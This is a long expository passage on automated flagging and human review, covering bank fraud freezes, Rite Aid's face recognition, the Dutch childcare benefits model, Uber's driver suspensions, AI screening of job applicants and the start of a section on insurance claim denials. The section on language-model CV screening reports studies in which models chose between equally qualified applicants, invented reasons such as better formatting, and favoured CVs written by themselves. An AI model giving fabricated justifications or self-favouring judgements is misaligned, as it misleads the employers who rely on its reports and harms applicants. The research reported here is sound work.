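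If the bank freezes every flagged account at its present setting, it freezes 11 honest customers for each fraudster. The freezes prevent more harm than they cause only if stopping one fraudster prevents, on average, more than 11 times the harm a freeze does to an honest customer. At the strict setting, the ratio of honest customers to fraudsters falls to about 1.4. A bank that counts only its own losses will tend to choose a setting that flags too many people, although complaints and departing customers give it some reason to consider the harm to honest customers.

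Now suppose a reviewer checks each flag before the bank acts, clearing nine in ten honest customers and mistakenly clearing one in ten fraudsters. The bank then penalises 810 fraudsters and 999 honest customers, so more than half of the people it penalises are still innocent. At 20 minutes a case, the reviews take 3,630 hours, roughly a year's work for two employees. That is a small amount of work to prevent about 9,000 wrongful freezes, but experiments on how people defer to alerts give reason to doubt that reviewers would be this accurate.

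### Banks: speed and silence

Banks have the strongest argument for acting on a warning before a person reviews it. A transfer can take seconds, and a criminal can move the money through several more accounts within minutes. If a reviewer confirms the fraud two days later, there may be nothing left to recover. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reported that its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024. The figure leaves out the honest customers whose payments the same systems held up, but it shows how much money a slower process could put at risk.

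Since October 2024, British law has let a bank hold a payment for up to four business days while it investigates, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster tricked the customer into making the payment or made it in the customer's name. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it. The bank still acts before it finishes investigating, but the hold has a deadline and stops one payment instead of blocking the whole account.

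Money laundering alerts work differently, because the law often forbids the bank to explain them to the customer. A British bank that suspects laundering reports it to the National Crime Agency and may have to wait for the agency's consent before moving the money. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does, the wait can last another 31 days, and a court can extend it by months. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal the report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act also bars a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

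The silence is meant to stop a launderer from hiding the money or destroying evidence, but it also applies to honest customers. Someone who has just sold a car and triggered an alert with a large deposit could explain it with one receipt if the bank could ask the right question. The harm depends on how often flags are right. If 8% are, a bank that says nothing to anyone leaves more than 11 innocent people uninformed for each launderer it avoids warning.

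Britain has tightened the rules on closing accounts. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice of a closure and a specific explanation. The exceptions include cases of suspected serious crime, so the new protection is weakest for customers who lose an account after a false money-laundering alert.

### Rite Aid: when staff cannot check a match

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to find shoppers it had previously suspected of theft or other misconduct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in a court complaint that the company had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. According to CBS News, the company disputed the allegations and said the system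 was a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC said the system was used in hundreds of stores.

Rite Aid's employees built the watchlist, and the company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible." The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, many with blurry or badly lit pictures. The software gave each possible match a score, and Rite Aid chose the threshold in consultation with the two companies that supplied the technology. When a score passed the threshold, an employee's phone displayed the two matched pictures and an instruction.

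The alerts generally left out the score, so the employee could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

Employees were supposed to check each match and act only if they believed it was accurate, but they had little to check it with. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company seldom verified that anyone had received it, and the training material hardly mentioned false positives. Employees were told to call out the person's name before asking them to leave, but they did not have to look at an identity document. Most entries had no name, and staff recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to a nameless entry.

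The FTC's evidence of errors is largely that people were matched far from the store that had added them to the list. In eight months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts at stores over 100 miles away. One picture, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", but Rite Aid kept the picture on the list. That picture accounted for nearly 5% of all the company's alerts in the period.

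In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake, which they could have caught by first comparing the two photographs on a phone.

Employees also went further than the alerts instructed. When an alert told them only to observe the shopper or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing them. A deployer that looks only at what its tool recommends will underestimate the harm an alert can do.

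The errors fell unevenly. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores with face recognition were. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were also significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. A higher threshold would have removed many of these alerts.

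Rite Aid had a policy that staff should record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two-thirds of the outcomes blank. The company therefore could not calculate how often staff overrode alerts or count its false positives. The New Zealand stores could report how many alerts their staff had rejected.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Any other biometric surveillance system, or face recognition after the ban, must meet many requirements. Rite Aid must test the system before use and every year after, under realistic conditions, and check outputs against independent evidence such as identity documents. It must record whether each output was accurate and what staff did about it. Every month it must review the watchlist and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong outputs. Under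 that rule, Rite Aid would have removed the Bronx picture within weeks if employees had recorded their results.

The order also requires Rite Aid to give a shopper written notice before staff take an action that could harm the shopper because of an output, or at the time if earlier notice is not possible. The notice must describe the action, explain how it relates to the output, and give contact details for complaints. Rite Aid may omit the notice only because of safety concerns or the nature of the incident. It must answer a complaint within 30 days of acknowledging it and state whether the output was wrong. The order sets no maximum error rate, but it forbids Rite Aid from using a system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs are likely to be accurate.

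The independent evaluators of the New Zealand trial estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour, such as assaults and threats, by 16%. But a shop can respond to an alert quickly without ejecting anyone. One employee can watch the shopper for a minute while a colleague compares the pictures. Because this check takes so little time, the case for acting before checking is much weaker in a shop than in a bank.

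### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households received the benefit at the time of a 2020 investigation by the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used a risk classification model to score applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines the score as a measure of the risk that an application was inaccurate. The office used the score to choose which new applications and changes an official would examine by hand.

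An official examined the high-risk files, but Amnesty found that the official received no information about why the model had scored them highly. An official who is told that a parent has claimed more hours than the nursery is open can look up the opening hours and close the case. With only a high risk score, the official has no particular claim to check, but can search the file for anything wrong and may read ordinary mistakes as confirmation of the score.

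The score also concerned inaccuracy, which is much broader than fraud because parents can get their hours or income wrong without meaning to deceive anyone. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. When the system selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and pursued them for repayment. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

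The model did not cause all of this. Officials also accused families by other routes, such as treating every customer of a childcare agency under suspicion as a possible fraudster. The model helped determine which families faced the repayment rules, but those rules, which officials applied harshly, would have ruined some families however the office had chosen its files.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data. The benefits office had already stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the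 model did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Officials may also have used the scores beyond their stated purpose. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), a letter to the Dutch parliament, the government hired the accountancy firm PwC to find out whether officials had used the model for anything other than choosing files. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) reports that officials had also run pilots based on the scores.

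When a tool chooses whom to investigate, the results can seem to confirm its choices. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents make mistakes equally often, in 5% of applications. If officials check 1,000 files from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find 50 mistakes in the first and five in the second. If the next version of the model is trained on these results without adjusting for the number of files checked, it will rate the first group as ten times as risky. Checking a random sample of files avoids this problem, as it does for scans at the bottom of a queue.

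Other governments score welfare recipients too. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and tested a model that the city of Rotterdam had used, and says the model systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. For flagged people, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the end of their benefits. As in the childcare scandal, the flag opened an investigation, and the penalty depended on how severely the city treated what it found.

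Denmark's social benefits agency uses about 60 algorithms to look for fraud, Fortune (2024) reported. Amnesty International examined four of them, with some data redacted. The algorithms draw on public databases covering residence, travel, citizenship, place of birth and family relationships, which Danish law allows. One, known as "Model Abroad", relies particularly on the recipient's nationality. In *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty criticised the lack of an effective remedy for people affected by these opaque systems.

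Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has continued to introduce similar tools. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that the department's own assessments had found them "riddled with bias", and that the department refused to disclose information people would need to challenge a wrong decision. Amnesty International (2026) has since published what it describes as the first comprehensive assessment of risk profiling against international human rights standards, covering welfare systems in Denmark and the Netherlands and residence permits in France. Amnesty objects to singling out possible offenders before any offence has taken place.

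Governments have a legitimate interest in finding fraud, but they cannot investigate every benefit recipient. Choosing whom to investigate by risk score may bother fewer honest people than choosing at random and finding the same amount of fraud, but only if the score predicts fraud and the check leaves honest people's payments alone. An agency that can recover an overpayment later has less need to suspend benefits during an investigation than a bank has to stop a transfer.

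### Uber: two reviewers and a symbolic act

Uber drivers work through an app, so Uber can end their work by closing their accounts. Four drivers challenged closures for alleged fraud. Uber said that software called ERAF had used dozens of rules to detect the suspicious behaviour, and that two employees on its risk team had then made the decision. Internal rules required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, explains why the Amsterdam Court of Appeal nevertheless held on 4 April 2023 that software alone had in effect decided three of the four closures.

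Uber had not explained to the court how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the staff worked at an office in Krakow and that Uber had not made clear their qualifications or knowledge. The court concluded that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". An earlier court had accepted Uber's account of human review, but the appeal ruling overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers.

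The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible. All four cases went through Uber's fraud process, and the difference was the interview. An interview can bring in facts that the software doesn't have, such as a closed road that explains a long detour, and two employees who look only at the software's evidence can't learn those facts. It doesn't prove, however, that the driver could have changed anyone's mind.

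Uber disagreed with the ruling and told reporters that it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the case concerned only a few British drivers between 2018 and 2020. The court found that Uber had failed to show what its reviewers contributed, which only the company could have shown. It did not find that the drivers were innocent of fraud, or that every closure by the team was automatic.

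The drivers also wanted to know what they had supposedly done. Uber argued that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets and that explaining them would help people get round them. This is a fair concern, because a driver who knows that the software reacts to detours of more than two miles can keep detours just under that limit. But the court held that this did not justify telling drivers nothing. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, the court required Uber to tell drivers the factors in a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. A company can therefore still keep its exact thresholds secret.

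In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's first response had not given two drivers the required explanation. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, reports that penalties were still growing by €4,000 a day. Uber had supplied more detail about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the profiling. Metikoš sees a gap in the law because the appeal court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. A driver whose case received a real review could have less right to know how the software had shaped the decision.

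A larger case followed over suspensions, Uber's first step against drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, says the case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

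Uber plans to appeal. In CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent closures. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which the software imposed before anyone had checked. An honest driver flagged by mistake would have lost income during the suspension. To estimate how many honest drivers were affected, an outsider would need to know how many suspensions there were, how long they lasted and how many Uber later lifted.

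## Filtering: how job applicants are rejected before anyone reads them

Job applicants whom software filters out may get a polite refusal or hear nothing, and they usually can't tell whether anyone opened their application. Uber drivers, by contrast, know at once when the company suspends their account.

Employers filter because they receive far more applications than they can read. In 2025, 360,000 people applied for 2,600 internships at the bank Goldman Sachs, according to Money Talks News' *It’s a ‘Paradox’* (2026). At three minutes each, reading them all would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. They reported that only five in every 100 applications reach an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).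 TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026) reports from the same survey that 79% used AI in hiring, typically to filter applications. Of the teams using it, 36% said they had found candidates they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Who sees the rejected applicants

A *knock-out question* asks for something the employer treats as essential, such as a driving licence or the right to work in the country, and the wrong answer ends the application. This takes only a fixed rule, not AI. Nobody sees the rejected applications unless someone looks for them, so an applicant who misread the question is rejected along with those who lack the licence. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, found that companies have kept these hard filters while adding newer kinds of model.

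A *match score* estimates how well an applicant fits the post. Pymetrics, an American developer, had applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each post, it trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that passed through this system. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average post attracted 2,404 applications, which they consider too many for any employer to review by hand. They did not observe what the employers did next, and they cite earlier research on smaller pools in which applicants in the bottom half of a ranking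 still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

A *ranked list* removes nobody, but the point where the recruiter stops reading acts as a threshold. Applications below it stay in the system, though the recruiter has no reason to open them.

With *automatic rejection*, the employer sets the software to send refusals without anyone seeing the applicants it refuses. Applicants sometimes infer this from the speed of a refusal. TechRadar's *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* reports a survey by JobAssist, a vendor, of 6,877 people in four countries who had applied for a job in the past year. Of these, 46% recalled at least one rejection within ten minutes of applying. A refusal that fast almost certainly came from software, but the software may have been checking a knock-out question. Black Enterprise's *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (2026) reports that 81% of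 American job seekers had been turned down in the past year without speaking to a recruiter or an AI interviewer, but that would include people whose CVs a recruiter had read carefully and declined.

In an *AI-scored interview*, software asks the questions and rates the answers. In Greenhouse's survey, 41% of respondents already used AI interviews at an early stage. The interviews are usually recorded, so a recruiter could watch the applicants who scored badly. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* that recruiters on the platform they studied mostly did not open the recordings. HireVue, a large supplier of such interviews, told USA Today that a human recruiter always makes the final decision.

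### Opening 50 of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter opens only the top 50 applications. The software has no "reject" setting, but the other 950 people are rejected without anyone reading their applications. Now suppose that 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, and that the top 50 include 36 men and 14 women.

**Selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied**

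The rates are 36 ÷ 600 = 6% and 14 ÷ 400 = 3.5%.

**Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate = 3.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.58**

In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted this *four-fifths guideline* in 1978, according to The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). An employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

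At 0.58, the ranking in the example is well below the line. Even if the recruiter then treats the 50 people on the shortlist fairly, this does not help the 386 people in the second group whose applications nobody opened.

With so few selections, however, the ratio is fragile.

| Opened from the group of 600 | Opened from the group of 400 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 17 | 0.77 |
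| 32 | 18 | 0.84 |

Swapping four applicants moves the employer from a clear failure to a pass. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance alone would produce:

**z = (difference in selection rates) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p is the selection rate for all applicants, 5%, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The result is about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A ranking unrelated to group would produce a gap this large about one time in 13. If the employer filled two such posts with the same results, z would rise to 2.5 and the gap would be statistically significant. An employer that hires rarely may therefore never gather enough cases to show that its tool has a problem, though the tool's developer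 might.

The guideline also measures only the balance between groups. Given enough applicants, a lottery would pass it, even though a lottery ignores whether an applicant would be a good nurse. The guideline doesn't consider whether the applicants in the two groups were equally qualified either. A large employer can pass even when the gap is certainly not due to chance, for instance by selecting 60% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.83.

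Whether a tool appears to discriminate also depends on which applications are counted together. Across all of Pymetrics' clients, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues argue that each job should be tested separately, because the federal guidelines apply to each job. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still match. When they tested each post separately, 10.6% of the posts with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those posts received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of posts and 15% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each post, it would have recommended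 another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

The games included no questions about race, and Pymetrics tried to remove racial gaps from every model it built. Most applicants did not state their race, so the true number of affected jobs is probably higher. Auditors can miss the pattern because the official guidance on New York City's hiring-tool law lets a vendor pool data from several employers.

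The guideline may soon lose its official standing. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC asked the White House to review a final rule, planned to take effect in January 2027, that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in June that it would be unconstitutional to hold employers liable for unequal effects alone. The National Law Review notes that the right to sue over adverse impact comes from a statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the rule does not change. New Jersey and Illinois also have their own rules on hiring software. Employers and researchers will probably keep using the 0.8 figure as a rule of thumb because it is simple and vendors' audit reports already rely on it.

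### The good applicants an employer never meets

An employer discovers a false positive when a highly ranked applicant does badly at interview, but it does not discover a false negative, a strong applicant whom the tool ranked low, because that person works elsewhere or stays unemployed. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, make the same point about early screening in general, where a false positive uses up interview time and a false negative removes a qualified person for good.

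Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and the ranking puts 30 of them in the top 50. The recruiter finds that 60% of the shortlist is suitable, compared with about 10% if the 50 applications had been picked at random. The employer will reasonably conclude that the tool works, but has no way of noticing the 70 suitable people whose applications nobody read.

The ranking's mistakes account for only 20 of the 70 suitable people who went unread. Even a perfect ranking would have left out the other 50, because the recruiter had time for only 50 applications. If the mistakes are random, the 20 may do better elsewhere, but if the tool consistently underrates people with, say, a gap in their career, the same people will lose out each time. Reading a random sample of the unread applications would help to reveal such a pattern, as it would with scans at the bottom of a queue. A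 sample of 50 from the 950 unread applications would contain about four suitable people and take as many hours to read as the shortlist.

Without such a check, the gap carries over into the next version of the tool. Pymetrics built its models from the employer's existing staff, so the examples of success left out anyone earlier recruiters had always turned away. Zhao and Wei describe a related flaw in models that learn from clicks and contacts. Those records reflect both who was qualified and whom the system happened to show, so a model can predict them well without improving hiring.

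### One vendor, many employers

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that protection weakens if both employers use the same tool. By 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used HireVue's software.

Pymetrics' records show that the company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for jobs with any of its clients over the next 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried the result for most of a year. Different employers also sometimes used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 shared models, and an applicant to two employers that shared one got the same assessment from both.

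Among people who applied to four posts, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each post had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and about one in 6,000 from all ten. That comparison is rough, because people who apply widely may choose more selective employers. Bommasani and colleagues made a better one using each post's actual rejection rate, and still found that people were rejected from every post they applied to more often than independent decisions would produce.

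They attribute the excess to the shared vendor, and support this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance would predict. But the researchers had designed them to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if ten careful employers judged them separately. The excess at Pymetrics probably reflects some of these differences as well as the effect of using one vendor.

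Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether anyone would be rejected for every job. They had Pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never sought. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people apply to only a handful of jobs. When the researchers simulated a wider but realistic search, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter.

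*Mobley v. Workday*, an American applicant's lawsuit against the vendor, also alleges repeated rejection by employers that use the same vendor. One advantage of sharing a vendor is that a correction to the tool reaches every client at once. Only the vendor's combined records could have revealed these patterns, since no single employer sees where else its applicants have been rejected.

### Can a language model pick the better CV?

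Pymetrics ignored CVs, but many employers now give them to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues tested whether these models choose the stronger applicant. Past hiring decisions are a poor standard to test against because they may have been wrong, so the researchers constructed pairs of CVs with a known right answer.

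For each of 186 real job advertisements, they generated a CV that met the essential requirements, a weaker version with one, two or three of those requirements deleted, and a stronger version with desirable extras added. Each model was given two CVs and could choose one or decline to choose. The table shows how often five of the nine models chose the better applicant. Each range covers two sets of test CVs written by different AI models.

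| Model | CVs one qualification apart | CVs three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For most models, over nine in ten errors were refusals to choose between two applicants. The strongest models seldom picked the weaker one. The effect of these errors therefore depends heavily on how an employer's system handles refusals. If it passes the pair to a recruiter, the error takes up a few minutes of the recruiter's time. A system that must rank everybody can't do this, and close calls are common where hundreds of similar people apply.

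Castleman and colleagues also paired equally qualified applicants whose names or awards suggested a different race or gender. The models should have declined to choose, but most picked one of the two more than 10% of the time. Some invented reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was alike. When the models had to choose, they tended to pick white men least often, the reverse of the bias some earlier studies found. GPT-5, however, showed almost no difference between groups.

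Accuracy was nine percentage points lower on average for real CVs, which came from an online forum and were anonymised. Larger and newer models generally did better, and the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since a model that can spot a missing certificate may still misjudge an unusual career.

The applicant's choice of writing software can matter as well. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots were common and had several language models produce their own versions. They then asked each model to choose between versions. Even after allowing for quality, the major models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own version over the human one. The results were mixed when both versions came from models.

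In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If ten in every 100 applicants with human-written CVs were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in every 100 of those using the employer's model would be. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63% with simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV or combining its vote with those of smaller models. The effect would be smaller at an employer whose recruiters read many of the applications themselves.

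Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports similar behaviour in two commercial recruitment platforms, which the campaign group tested in July 2026 or earlier. Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though they lacked obvious information. Identical CVs also received different scores on different attempts, so an applicant near the threshold could pass on one attempt and fail on another.

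If applicants respond by using AI, the wording that gets their CV past the software may also lead a recruiter to reject it. Almost 90% of the recruiters in Greenhouse's survey admitted they had probably rejected real applicants because they believed AI had generated the application.

### Recruiters who use the list and recruiters who skip it

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares a tool's choices with those of the people using it at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job before they search, but they can skip the list and search for themselves. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months, and recruiters used the list for 37,070 of them.

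For each selection, Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database who were selected by the share of men who were. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being selected.

| Selection | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top picks, with nobody checking | 0.70 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |
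| People contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, people chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Automatically contacting the top picks would have produced the least balanced result. The result was more balanced when recruiters chose from the list, and more balanced still when they searched afterwards. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its imbalance from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photographs.

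The study's proposal that using the list made recruiters fairer is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use it, often according to the type of job. The software's own picks were also slightly better balanced in the jobs where recruiters used the list, at 0.71, than across all jobs, so the jobs may explain part of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio also compares everyone in the database, not only people qualified for the post, although men were still over-represented in 85% of job categories when Kaya and Bogers examined each separately. Kaya works for Jobindex.

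Recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per job on average and contacted 23 people, whichever method they used. The other 180,000 or so people in the database had not applied for that job, so they lost less than a rejected applicant does, but their CVs were no more likely to be read.

### AI interviews: better finalists, fewer applicants

The best evidence that AI screening can improve hiring comes from two randomised experiments by Aka and colleagues. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, adapts its questions to the answers and gives the recruiter a rating for each skill. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with the company.

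In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The recruiter saw a CV and a keyword-based score for every applicant, plus the interview report for a random half. A hiring manager who didn't know which group anyone was in then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Because there were only 140 finalists, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 percentage points.

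The reports seem to have helped by exposing exaggerated CVs. About 21% of people who completed the interview in the second experiment listed a required skill on their CV but could not demonstrate it to the software at all. An independent developer checked 60 interviews and agreed with 96% of the software's judgements. The reports also helped people whose CVs undersold them. When Aka and colleagues ranked applicants by interview instead of CV, those who rose most averaged 2.7 years' experience, and those who fell most averaged 5.6.

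The second experiment tested the AI interview as an employer would use it, as a required step for one junior post with 34,493 applicants. About 19 of 35 finalists in the AI group passed the human interview, compared with 12 of 35 in the group without AI. The difference is in the same direction as in the first experiment, but a gap of seven people could easily be chance, and the AI group's finalists were chosen from more applicants.

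Of the 25,536 people invited to the AI interview, 19,133 never completed it. The recruiter had their CVs and was free to shortlist them, but in practice considered only people who had done the interview. This excluded about three-quarters of those invited, though nobody had set a rule rejecting them.

Applicants who did not finish the interview had CV scores averaging only 1.4 points out of 100 below those of applicants who finished. Five months later, 16% of them reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 22% of those who finished. Aka and colleagues think this suggests that finishing reflects how keenly someone is looking for work. An employer may be happy to select for that, but a long interview with a machine also puts off people who are short of time or have other offers. Aka and colleagues cite another experiment, with roughly 3,000 applicants, in which a required AI-scored interview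 cut the number who continued by about 53%. The best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave.

Applicants who complete an AI interview do not always get an answer. The Irish Times reports that in an earlier Greenhouse survey, 9% of Irish job seekers who had completed one said they had progressed to the next round, and 39% said they had never heard back.

The gains may not carry over to other jobs. Both experiments covered junior technical posts, where CVs are least informative, and neither measured how well the people hired did their jobs. Some earlier research on CV screening also favours the tools. Aka and colleagues cite one study in which a screening model chose better than human reviewers and got more interviews for unconventional candidates, and another in which managers who overruled a job-test score hired people who left sooner.

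### Who recruiters think decides

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Nearly all of them believed that they made the hiring decisions, but this was hard to reconcile with how they described their work. One, whose employer's tool did the first screening, said she didn't have to double-check whom it had filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" send on the 15% of applicants whom a bot had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and had told the bot what to do.

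The second recruiter has a point, since writing the bot's instructions gives her real control over how every applicant is screened. But writing them doesn't tell her whether the bot applied them correctly to any particular applicant among the 85% it held back. If she always advances the people the bot approves and never opens the other applications, its output is in effect the decision at that stage for every applicant.

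AI also shaped the decisions that the recruiters made themselves. Several used it to draft the job description, interview questions and marking scheme, and to summarise the candidates' answers. One said it was very uncommon for anyone to go back to the transcript. A recruiter who reads only the summary can overrule the software's conclusion, but has only the facts it selected to go on. Surati and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which AI recommendations influenced people's choice of candidates.

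Interviews with 22 volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, and they record what recruiters said rather than what they did. In Greenhouse's survey, 49% of respondents said they were bringing people in earlier to monitor the AI's decisions. Whether that helps rejected applicants depends on which applications those people read.

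## Claims denial: how a rule or a prediction becomes a refusal to pay

An American health insurer usually can't refuse a claim on medical grounds without opening the file, although a recruiter can turn down 950 applicants that way. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review the claim first, and many policies promise members the same, so these refusals normally go out under a doctor's name. How much the software decided depends on how the case reached the doctor and what the doctor did before signing.

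The doctor has to judge whether a treatment is *medically necessary*, meaning that the patient's condition justifies it under the rules of the policy. Insurers check this at three points. Under prior authorisation, a clinic asks for approval before it treats the patient, who may go without the treatment if the insurer refuses. In a *continued-stay review*, the insurer checks whether someone already in a nursing facility still needs to be there. If it decides they don't, the patient has to leave or start paying. In an ordinary claim review, the insurer checks when the bill arrives after treatment, and a refusal can leave the patient to pay it.

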